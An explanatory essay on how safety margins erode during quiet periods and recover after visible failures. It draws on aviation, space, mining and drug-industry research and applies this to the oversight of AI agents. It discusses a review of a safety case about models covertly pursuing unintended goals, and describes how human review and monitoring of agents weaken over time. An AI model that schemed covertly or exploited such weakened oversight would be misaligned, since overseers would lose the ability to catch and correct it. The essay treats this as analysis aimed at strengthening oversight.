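# Accident-driven cycles in the oversight of AI: how safety margins erode, return and erode again

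## What a safety margin is and why it moves

A safety margin is the distance between the way people normally run a system and the point at which it fails. In many hazardous industries this distance shrinks while nothing goes wrong, grows after a bad accident, and then starts to shrink again. Engineers and psychologists developed most of the ideas for describing this cycle in the 1990s, from cases such as ferries, railways and power stations, and later applied them to hospitals. The same ideas apply to the oversight of AI, where many checks cost money, slow work down and are easy to relax a little at a time.

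*Beyond Ordinary Part 2*, a trade blog post from Work Safety Hub, gives the example of a company with a good safety system. When a financial crisis hits and orders drop, managers cut back on training and put off replacing a machine. The system slowly gets worse until there is an incident. Inspectors find that the training records are out of date and the machine's certificate has lapsed, and everyone agrees that there should have been more training. If the company now pays for the training and the machine, it is back where it began, and it will be tempted to make the same cuts in the next lean year.

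Erosion is the gradual loss of a safety margin through many small relaxations, such as trimming training. Restoration is the return of that margin, for example by paying for the training again. A visible failure triggers restoration. This is an accident that people notice, hear about publicly and blame on the hazard in question. A quiet period is a stretch of time without a visible failure.

### Three boundaries

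In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out to explain why safety margins shrink even when people are only doing their ordinary jobs. His group at the Risø National Laboratory began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. It then moved into psychology, management and finally law, because it kept finding causes further from the machine when it studied accident records.

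Accident reviews at the time often attributed 70 to 80 per cent of cases to human error. Rasmussen found this of little use. Nobody follows work rules exactly, because the people who write them cannot foresee local conditions. Following every rule slows work so much that civil servants can do it as a form of strike. After any accident, an investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule, and that person was often following established practice.

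Rasmussen replaced the focus on errors with a space in which the current way of working is a point surrounded by three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure goes out of business. Past the workload boundary, the job demands more than staff can accept. Past the boundary of acceptable performance, or accident boundary, people can lose control of the hazard. Workers have a good deal of freedom within these boundaries, which they use to try shortcuts and different orders of tasks. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random jostling of gas molecules.

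However, the point drifts in one direction, because managers look for savings to avoid economic failure and workers look for easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Rasmussen called these pressures the cost gradient and the effort gradient. Together they move the point towards the accident boundary, without anyone having chosen to be less safe. The pressure from costs, deadlines and rivals is called production pressure.

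One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, described how an overworked and undermanned crew left harbour with the bow doors open while management pressed them to keep to a tight schedule. Rasmussen traced the causes further back. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, and the company's transfer of the ship to Zeebrugge had helped to change the docking procedure. Each department was trying to save money or time in its own area, and in daily work none was likely to see how its choices combined with the others'.

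Layers of protection make the drift harder to see. A hazardous plant normally has several defences, so when one lapses, the others still hold. How close one worker is to the accident boundary then depends on which defences people elsewhere have let lapse. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates, until some trigger causes an accident. If someone had removed that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

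People also use up the margins that engineers add. Rasmussen expected workers to adapt to a wider margin by operating closer to the new limit, and gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while they last.

The accidents he cited for this migration, Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all came from court reports. They support the claim that a long drift preceded these particular disasters, but they can't show how common drift is, because companies that drift partway and stop aren't the subject of inquiries. The picture also has no scale for measuring distance, and nothing in it except the campaigns regularly moves the point back.

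### The limit that people accept

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) added an account of how the margin returns. It applied the three boundaries to hospitals, drawing on Richard Cook's field of anaesthesia at the University of Chicago, and added a marginal boundary some way inside the accident boundary to mark how far an organisation is prepared to go. An organisation needs this line because it does not know exactly where the accident boundary lies, and only an accident shows this unambiguously. Crossing the marginal boundary without reaching the accident boundary produces a near miss, an event that could have been an accident but caused little or no harm. People who recognise that they have crossed the marginal boundary quickly move back inside it.

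The marginal boundary can move because it rests on social agreement. It usually jumps inwards after painful and publicised accidents, and may creep outwards during long spells without them. The creep starts when cost and workload tempt an organisation to go a little past the boundary, which Cook and Rasmussen called "flirting with the margin". Nothing bad follows, at least not at once. After enough of these excursions, the boundary shifts to where people now work, and what used to be the marginal zone becomes normal operation. A plot of the boundary over time would look like a sawtooth.

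In one of their cases, staff called off an operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic. The patient would have needed an intensive care bed afterwards, but the person in the bed staff had counted on had got worse and still needed it. Staff had gone ahead because it had become routine to begin surgery expecting a bed to come free. Presumably, starting without a bed would once have counted as crossing the line.

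"Going solid" is nuclear slang for a boiler filling completely with water, which makes it suddenly hard to control. A hospital goes solid when all its units are full. In Cook and Rasmussen's example, patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room because there was no intensive care bed free. Patient C was in an intensive care bed waiting for a place on a ward, and patient D was in the ward waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. When units depend on each other this closely, a late lift home can delay surgery, and the point that represents how the hospital is operating moves in large jumps. The risk of an accident therefore depends on the size of the jumps as well as the distance to the accident boundary, and a limit that has crept towards that boundary during a long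 quiet period leaves little room for a jump.

Cook and Rasmussen described the step and the creep as tendencies, gave no measurements of either, and noted that there were few research results in this area. They made an exception for so-called high-reliability organisations, such as American commercial aviation and nuclear power, which keep the marginal boundary fairly fixed and have an accurate shared idea of where they are operating. Regulators usually watch these organisations closely. So organisations can avoid the sawtooth, at least for a time, and it takes evidence to tell whether a particular one shows it.

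### Production against protection

In Reason's account, the senior people in every organisation divide limited money, equipment, staff and time between production and safety. The two goals agree in the long run but compete in the short run, and Reason gave two main grounds for expecting production to win. First, spending on production has fairly certain results, while spending on safety does not, because chance plays a large part in whether an accident happens. Second, news about production arrives quickly and clearly, while news about safety is mostly negative, patchy and often deceptive, and may only become compelling after a major accident or a string of incidents. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls this balancing act the "management dilemma" in its safety guidance.

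Reason later drew the trade-off as a diagram in a 1997 book, which Work Safety Hub describes. At one end is bankruptcy, from spending too much on protection, and at the other is catastrophe, from spending too little. Long periods without a serious accident can steadily erode protection, because people easily forget to fear things that rarely happen. The margin also shrinks if output grows while protection stays the same.

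In both cases the organisation has in effect given up protection for more output. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", which they credit to Hirschhorn. Under this law, every system always runs at its capacity, and people soon use any improvement or new technology to do more.

Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, used the phrase "the unrocked boat" for the years in which a safety margin erodes. Perin had coined it for the largely event-free years before the Clapham Junction rail disaster, when safeguards gradually wore away. Reason thought it fitted the Challenger space shuttle, the Piper Alpha oil platform and Barings Bank equally well. Shortly before Barings collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said there was no excuse for not having put balancing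 the books first, "But there was always something else more pressing".

Goals other than profit can also displace protection. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, Royal Navy captains won promotion by keeping their ships sparkling. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed, which left them unable to keep water out. Britain was not at war with any major power in those years, so no enemy exploited the weakness.

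These accounts are all verbal. In *Organizational Accidents* (2012), Goh, Love and colleagues later built a formal causal model of production and protection and used it to study a fatal rock fall in Tasmania.

### What oversight of AI consists of

Oversight of AI means the human and automated checks that can notice, stop or correct what an AI system does. People may approve actions before the system takes them, and people or other software may monitor it as it works. Developers test a system before release, isolate it from computers and data it does not need, and sometimes let outsiders audit the system and these checks.

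Most of a safety margin can erode gradually. A company might, for example, set an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to work on its software. At first a person approves every command. Staff soon tire of approving harmless ones, so they exempt commands that only read files. Later they exempt changes within a single project, and eventually everything outside a short list of dangerous commands. The share of actions that a person reviews falls from all of them to a few per cent without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

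The other checks also have settings that can be loosened. Monitoring can cover all of an agent's activity, or a sample, or only the work that customers see. A testing period of six weeks can become four weeks and then ten days, particularly if a rival is about to release something. An environment with no internet connection can gain access to one server, then to a list of approved sites, then to any site. Some loosening changes none of these settings. A review still officially takes place when the reviewer has ten seconds for each request, but a tired person with that little time will approve nearly everything.

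A few parts of oversight are closer to all-or-nothing. An outside auditor either has a legal right of access or does not, and a law that requires approval before release stays in force until someone repeals it. Removing either takes an open decision, which opponents can contest. But the scope of an audit can narrow quietly while the right to hold one remains.

A developer can lose safety margin without changing its oversight. If an agent takes ten times as many actions as last year and the same staff review the same number, the share reviewed falls to a tenth of what it was. A more capable model may also do more damage with each unreviewed action, which in Rasmussen's terms moves the accident boundary closer to the operating point.

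His other two boundaries also apply fairly well to AI. An AI developer reaches the boundary of economic failure when it loses customers to rivals with faster or cheaper products, and the workload boundary when reviewers get more requests than they can read. Doing fewer or quicker checks relieves both pressures. It is less clear whether AI developers also pull the accepted limit back after a failure. The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was the first major chance to find out.

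### Cycle, decline and trend

In a cycle, the safety margin repeatedly erodes until a visible failure prompts people to restore it. In a one-way decline, an accident may halt the erosion for a while, but the lost margin does not come back. In a steady trend, the margin grows or shrinks at about the same pace whether or not accidents happen, because the cause is something else, such as cheaper monitoring software or a growing volume of work.

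The invented figures below show the percentage of an AI agent's actions that staff review in each of nine successive quarters. Visible failures occur at the end of quarters 3 and 6.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 80 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 65 | 45 | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| One-way decline | 80 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Steady trend | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

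The first and last quarters alone are not enough to tell the cycle from the trend. The timing of the rises distinguishes them, because in a cycle the margin rises soon after visible failures and rarely at other times. A single fall and rise are not enough to establish a cycle either, since they fit a one-off reform equally well. A cycle can also occur on top of a downward trend, with each restoration stopping a little short of the one before.

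Accident counts are a poor substitute for figures like these. With a 5 per cent chance of an accident each year, the probability of ten quiet years in a row is about 60 per cent. If erosion doubles the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the probability is still about 35 per cent, so an organisation that has become twice as dangerous will often go a decade without an accident. *In Search of Safety* compares a system to a ball-bearing on top of a metal block, where constant small jolts threaten to topple it. Blocks vary in shape, and the fact that the ball has not yet fallen is weak evidence about the shape of the block beneath it. Chance can also mislead in the opposite direction. After an unlucky run of accidents, the next few years will probably be calmer even if nobody has restored the safety margin.

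A quiet record may also mean that nobody is reporting accidents. Reason quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people did not notify each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, so nobody could learn from them. Anyone relying on the information those people shared would have seen a quiet record until Chernobyl.

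## Why oversight weakens while nothing goes wrong

Safety margins mostly shrink through decisions that look reasonable at the time. Alaska Airlines flew the MD-80, a passenger jet with a horizontal tail that moves up and down on a large screw. The nut on that screw wears away unless mechanics keep it greased. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer, Douglas, recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours, which could mean grounding each aircraft every few weeks. *Why we need new accident models*, by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, traces what happened to this interval.

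| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

In 2000 the thread of the nut gave way on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines had shaped the maintenance standards. Each extension after 1985 lengthened the greasing interval by between 20 and 60 per cent, so nobody had to defend going from 300 hours to 2,550. The screw that investigators recovered showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval either, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease, about twice what the schedule allowed.

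### Daily costs and invisible benefits

An airline can count the extra flying hours it gains by greasing its aircraft less often, but nobody can count the crashes that greasing prevented. In this case mechanics could at least measure the wear, by checking the play between the nut and the screw. But nobody required them to keep the readings, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing them, so there was no record of the wear getting worse.

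The same imbalance affects the oversight of AI. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 commands a day from an AI agent and spends 15 seconds on each, which takes 50 minutes a day. If one command in 100,000 would do serious harm, the engineer will see one about every two working years, and has to be paying attention at that moment. Even catching it looks minor, because people see only an odd command that did not run.

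In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) traced the conflict that Reason described between production and safety to a difference in timing. Organisations measure performance over weeks or months, but a lack of safety shows only over years, and few managers work to budgets that long.

Marais's thesis also describes patterns of behaviour that recur in accidents across industries. In one of them, "Cycles of Error", managers making a decision such as a rocket launch can err by going ahead when it is unsafe or by delaying when it is safe. They can't know for certain which situation they are in, so being stricter about unsafe launches means more needless delays. The delays are easy to see. When NASA missed the launch date for its ASTRO mission, it lost the chance to study Halley's comet for at least 76 years. As missed opportunities accumulate, managers begin to worry more about delay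 than about accidents, until an accident reverses their priorities.

### What a quiet record proves

Complacency, another of Marais's patterns, begins with a high accident rate. Close oversight brings the rate down, until people stop believing that an accident can happen and the oversight starts to look like a waste of money. They then cut inspections and training. Accidents don't increase immediately, because the system has some inertia, so the cuts look correct. When accidents increase later, few people connect them with cuts made years before.

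The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how people come to accept a breach of safety rules when it repeatedly causes no disaster. Dekker cites a similar remark by the writer William Langewiesche, who thought Murphy's law was wrong because "everything that can go wrong usually goes right".

We can calculate how much a run of successes proves. Suppose a system faces *n* independent trials and has a chance *p* of failing in each one. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure still allow a rate of 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of an accident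 is below 1 per cent a quarter would take about 300 quarters without an accident, or 75 years.

Bayes' rule shows how far a period without accidents should change someone's opinion of a system's safety. Suppose a manager thinks a system is equally likely to be safe, with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a quarter, or dangerous, with a rate of 5 per cent. The hazard rate is the chance of an accident in the next period, given that none has happened so far. A safe system has a 99.2 per cent chance of going eight quarters without an accident (0.999⁸), and a dangerous one has a 66.3 per cent chance (0.95⁸). After eight such quarters, the manager's belief that the system is dangerous should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 66.3 / (66.3 + 99.2), or 40 per cent. If the dangerous system's hazard rate is only 1 per cent, the same two years should barely change the manager's belief.

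| Hazard rate of the dangerous system, per quarter | Its chance of eight quiet quarters | Belief that the system is dangerous after eight quiet quarters | Quiet time needed to lower that belief to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 40% | about 15 years |
| 1% | 92% | 48% | about 81 years |

A single accident is much stronger evidence. In the first case it would raise the belief from 50 per cent to 98 per cent.

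The quiet years justify a little more confidence. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of an accident in the next quarter falls from 2.55 per cent to 2.06 per cent. But if the manager loosens oversight in response, and this raises the hazard rate by more than about a quarter, an accident becomes more likely than it seemed at the start.

Both calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI developers keep replacing theirs. Eight quiet quarters spread over four generations of a model amount to only two for each. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related problem. Google DeepMind had published a safety case to show that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough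 to use. Under the company's testing policy, if a model stayed below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, testers assumed that any model built before the next regular tests would too. The outside reviewers objected that the company was working to add many of the abilities that could undermine the argument, and they wanted developers to justify how long such a case stays valid. They also warned that staff might rely too heavily on a current model and let safeguards weaken, leaving gaps for a later model to exploit.

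### Near misses that count as successes

Near misses are more informative than quiet periods because they happen more often than accidents. Suppose they are ten times as common, so that the dangerous system has a 50 per cent chance of one each quarter and the safe system a 1 per cent chance. Eight quarters without a near miss would lower the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 50 per cent to less than half a per cent. A single near miss would instead raise it from 50 to 98 per cent, as much as an accident would.

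People often treat a near miss as a success instead of a warning. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes studies in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure. In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

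Dillon and Tinsley found that sensible updating of the risk estimate did not fully explain the second result. A system that has come through one more trial may be a little safer, but participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Showing a complacent team the correct probability may therefore change little, because the team may already accept it.

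Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later ran similar studies about floods and hurricanes. According to a Newswise release, people who had escaped an earlier flood by luck chose less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate. The pattern held for both professional risk analysts and members of the public.

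Near misses can encourage risk or discourage it, and *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when each happens. *Close encounters* (Dillon) attributes the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that they avoided take more risks afterwards, while those who see a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) tested this with a hurricane threat. Participants who learned of an earlier near miss that did no damage took fewer precautions than those who had no such information or who learned of a near miss with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic but had not changed their general appetite for risk.

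These experiments relied largely on imagined situations, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. They found that needless evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

An AI developer also has to interpret near misses. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder and an engineer restores it from a backup within minutes. The engineer could write in the log that the backups worked, or that the agent deleted the wrong folder. Both are true, but a team that reads only the first will probably feel safer and may give the agent access to more folders.

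### Records that improve as checks weaken

Weaker checks find fewer problems, so an organisation's records can improve while the danger grows. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a quarter, 100 of them break a rule, and staff review a random half. They will find about 50 violations. A year later the agent breaks the rules 200 times a quarter, but staff review only 5 per cent of all its actions, so they find about 10. Recorded violations have fallen by 80 per cent while actual violations have doubled. Dividing the number found by the share reviewed estimates the true totals, 100 and 200, as long as staff choose the actions at random and recognise violations.

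Marais gives an example from American aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, they fell to about a sixth. Near-collisions presumably didn't become that much rarer, but anyone who relied on the reports would have thought flying had become much safer.

Poor reporting also invalidates the calculation about near misses. If staff record only one near miss in 20, the dangerous system has a 2.5 per cent chance of a recorded near miss each quarter. Eight quarters with no recorded near misses should then lower the estimated chance that the system is dangerous only to 45 per cent. A manager who assumed the reports were complete would put it below half a per cent.

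Reports can also stop without anyone hiding anything. Dekker points out that before 1985, Alaska Airlines might have counted it as an incident if mechanics failed to check the tail screw for wear within 2,500 hours. By 1996 much longer gaps were normal and the regulator had agreed to them, so there was nothing to report. Mechanics often greased the screw outside at night, sometimes in the rain, standing in the basket of a lift truck and working through two access panels that barely had room for one hand. One mechanic had started wearing a head lamp. Nobody reported these conditions because the job was always done this way, and Dekker doubts that a better reporting culture would have helped.

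Managers can affect how much staff report. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders backed up their talk about safety and stressed the importance of its projects, according to Design World. Success can also lead decision makers to settle into established routines and look less for improvements, according to a Georgetown McDonough School of Business article about an airline study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley.

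One of Marais's patterns suggests that even real progress on safety can weaken oversight. A programme that reduces incidents makes a system safer at first, but beyond a certain point staff have so few incidents to study that they lose their sense of how the system fails.

### When rivals relax first

Suppose two AI developers each test a new model for six weeks before releasing it. As long as both do so, neither loses customers because of it. One then cuts its testing to two weeks, and its next model reaches the market four weeks earlier. The other developer still spends as much on staff and computers for testing as before, but now also loses the customers who will not wait. If it cuts its testing to two weeks too, the rival's advantage disappears and both developers' models get four weeks less testing. Neither can then go back to six weeks alone without falling behind.

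The rival with shorter tests will probably also seem to have been right. Even if those tests leave it with a 5 per cent chance of an accident each quarter, it has about a two in three chance of getting through two years without one. Meanwhile, managers at the cautious company can ask why they are still paying for longer tests.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this production pressure as having few precedents outside wartime. A handful of developers compete for customers while the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. Any evaluation that might delay a release threatens a developer's position. Over time, people who want to slow down have to prove that a release is dangerous, when those who want to release it should have to prove that it is safe. The pressure is probably weaker where customers value caution,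 and the paper acknowledges that safety is part of some developers' commercial identity.

Competition also affects the standard by which people judge a developer. In the pattern Marais calls "Eroding Safety Goals", an organisation that falls short of its safety target can either improve its safety or lower the target, and lowering the target is quicker and cheaper. Repeatedly postponing the deadline has much the same effect. Marais suggested tying the target to an outside standard, so that reductions are harder to make and easier to notice. Older industries built such standards over decades, often after accidents. In AI, Barkett and colleagues found no mature standard, so common industry practice becomes the baseline. When a leading developer relaxes its checks, the others therefore look stricter without having changed anything.

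### Do these mechanisms operate inside AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues studied the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and identified four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, the failure of safety information to reach the people who could act on it, and the weakening of independent oversight. They argue that AI developers treat good scores on standard tests and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter rules on the next. Safety researchers work apart from the teams that build products, and several have resigned publicly, saying that their companies put products first.

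Barkett and colleagues think the weakening of independent oversight is perhaps the furthest advanced of the four. Developers write their own safety policies, run the tests themselves and decide whether they have passed. Most of the expertise needed to check this work comes from building the models, so outsiders fall further behind each year. In their view, a company can therefore follow every safety procedure and still drift towards an accident.

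Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no measurements of any developer's safety margin. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power and rail. But the review looked at studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance, which are likely to come from places where the idea seemed to fit, so its support is weaker than it sounds.

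The paper acknowledges other limits too. Engineers can take out a worn seal and measure it, but the warning signs in an AI system are vaguer, and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a fault. People who work on AI safety are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. The paper partly treats companies and governments as the same kind of organisation, although their incentives differ. Most importantly, the full evidence of drift becomes available only after a disaster. The resignations and the revisions to safety policies fit the theory, but they also fit the view that developers are learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

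### Relaxation that is justified

Some relaxation is a correct response to evidence. People tend to write the first rules for a new technology when they know least about it, and may well make them too strict. Marais accepts that an organisation operating well inside its limits can perform better without becoming less safe. Suppose staff have reviewed 30,000 commands in which an AI agent only read files, and none did any harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of harmful commands is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the files contain nothing sensitive, a single mistake would do little damage, so staff can reasonably let these commands run without approval. This may even make the system safer, because reviewers have more attention left for dangerous requests. The case for relaxing is much weaker for rare and severe failures, because nobody can collect enough trials.

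Alaska Airlines was checking the tail screws on its MD-80s for wear every 2,500 flight hours. Douglas, the manufacturer, recommended a check every 3,600 hours, so the airline could have justified waiting that long. Instead it extended the interval to 5,000 hours in 1985, then to about 6,400 and finally to about 9,550, without a running record of wear to justify any of these changes. In 1997 mechanics found that the wear on the aircraft that later crashed was exactly at the permitted limit. Six days later, after another check gave a better reading, the airline put the aircraft back into service with the same parts.

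The way a developer relaxes its checks would help to show whether it is learning or drifting. A developer that is learning can show that it set the condition for relaxing a check in advance and met it while the full check was still in place. It then keeps reviewing a random sample of the actions that the check used to cover, and restores the check if the sample gets worse, without waiting for an accident. A developer that is drifting relaxes checks first and finds reasons later, and almost all of its changes loosen oversight.

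Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run on the published history of developers' safety policies. If developers are learning, policy changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds at which precautions apply should become stronger or more precise. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitive events such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive. Nobody has published the results of such a test.

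A record of changes to developers' safety policies would be hard to interpret, because a new model often brings fresh safety findings and new competition in the same week. Policies also leave out much of what matters, such as how long reviewers spend on each request. The most useful cases would be those where safety findings and competition push in opposite directions, such as when a developer discovers a dangerous behaviour in its own model in the same month that a rival releases a better one. If developers usually tighten their rules in such months, they are probably learning from what they find.

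## How a visible failure restores oversight and how the lesson fades

In 2002, foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Early the next year, foam came loose again during the launch of Columbia, which broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the accident's investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The fault was much the same on both flights, but only the second flight was a visible failure.

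### What makes a failure count

Political scientists call a disaster like the loss of Columbia a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 for a crisis that draws officials' attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure it. In Birkland's version, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or shows that harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one area or group. Policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time. This last condition probably matters because a company or agency that learns of a failure first can decide how to describe it, or whether to mention it at all.

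Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change what governments work on. Birkland calls such disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that governments tend to act after several events rather than one, and that disasters in neighbouring places can add to the pressure.

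Reform is more likely when an accident causes severe or widespread harm. It is also more likely when the accident is sudden, because the people in charge can blame chance instead of their own decisions, and presumably find it easier to support a response. But if everyone blames an accident on bad luck, nobody has much reason to look for the safeguard that had eroded.

People also have to agree on what went wrong, because the cause they settle on narrows the choice of remedies. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy. Rival groups promote their own accounts of the problem, partly to crowd out the others.

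A failure is more likely to restore oversight if somebody has already worked out a remedy. In Kingdon's theory, change becomes possible when a recognised problem coincides with a favourable political mood and an available solution. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Some remedies for weak oversight of AI are also readily available. A developer that has exempted most of an agent's commands from human approval can withdraw the exemptions in an afternoon, but a government without qualified inspectors would need years to train people to examine AI models.

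Birkland's definition is a poor fit for harm that builds up slowly. DeLeo and colleagues tested the definition on COVID-19, which experts had expected and which spread worldwide. The pandemic received a great deal of attention in the *New York Times* and in Congress, but by early 2021 the researchers saw little learning that would help with the next pandemic. They also warn against treating a new law as proof of learning, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

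### Drug companies after a serious error

A focusing event explains why governments act. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied why organisations that have learned from an error later change back. They developed a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on all the drug companies that introduced a medicine approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004.

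Liu and Triantis, who later built a simulation on the study, quote its definition of serious errors in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*: "organizational processes that result in failure with significantly adverse outcomes". For a drug company, this could mean withdrawing a drug on safety grounds, failing to get FDA approval for a new drug, or having to add a boxed warning to a drug's label. Of the 146 companies, 48 had at least one serious error in the study period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. The researchers measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and scientific articles connected with new clinical trials.

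After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more testing and published more of these articles. The extra caution then declined. Haunschild and colleagues say an error has a dual role, because it pushes a company towards safety and away from innovation. Polidoro's explanation is that an organisation can't give equal attention to both. He said that not one data point in the sample supported earlier research holding that a company could be equally good at two competing goals.

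If they are right, restoring safety margins helps to erode them again. A company that files fewer patents this year will probably have fewer new drugs to sell later, and investors will notice. So the cost of caution becomes clearer each year, as the accident that justified it moves further into the past.

Other explanations fit some of the same results. A company that has just lost a profitable drug has less money for research, so its patent applications might fall even if its priorities had not changed. The FDA may ask for more trials after a safety problem, in which case testing would rise and then drop once the company had completed them, even if nobody had forgotten the lesson. The measure of error also includes the FDA's refusals to approve drugs, which are cases where oversight worked and the drug did not reach the market. Eight years is also a short time to observe a company have an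 error, relax and have another. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the swing towards safety and back than for a full repeating cycle.

UT Austin News reports that the caution declined, without giving a rate. Research on rockets and coal mines does put numbers on the fading.

### Rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit learn from failure and from success. A failed launch is hard to hide, so the records are fairly complete. They examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the chance of a failed launch depended on factors such as the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations with past failures were less likely to have a launch fail than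 those with none on record.

Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the knowledge faded. In their model, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures after one year, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. The second figure applies to a small amount of knowledge, because the researchers found little significant learning from success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Madsen and Desai added that other industries might differ.

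Some of the benefit may come from which organisations stayed in business. Those that give up after a failure have no later launches to count, so those that carry on are probably more capable. An organisation with no failures may also be new, with an untried rocket. The results still fit the near-miss experiments, since Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned poorly from near misses and small failures. NASA's response to the foam on Atlantis is an example.

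### Coal mines

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined whether American coal mines learn from deaths, using data on 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. BYU, Madsen's university, reports that for two years after a fatal accident, another one at the same mine was about 85 per cent less likely. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident made a fatal one only 7 per cent less likely, and only for a year.

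Mines also learned from each other's accidents. A fatal accident at one mine made another fatal accident about 2.5 to 3 per cent less likely at any mine in the country. This wider effect was stronger three or four years later, probably because regulation had tightened by then, before it also faded.

The 85 per cent estimate is less certain than it looks because it rests on few events. Madsen put the average mine's rate at one fatal accident in about 250 years. At that rate, if nobody learned anything, the 938 accidents would have been followed by only seven or eight repeats within two years. An 85 per cent fall would leave about one. The real numbers are probably higher, because large mines have more accidents than small ones, but they are still low.

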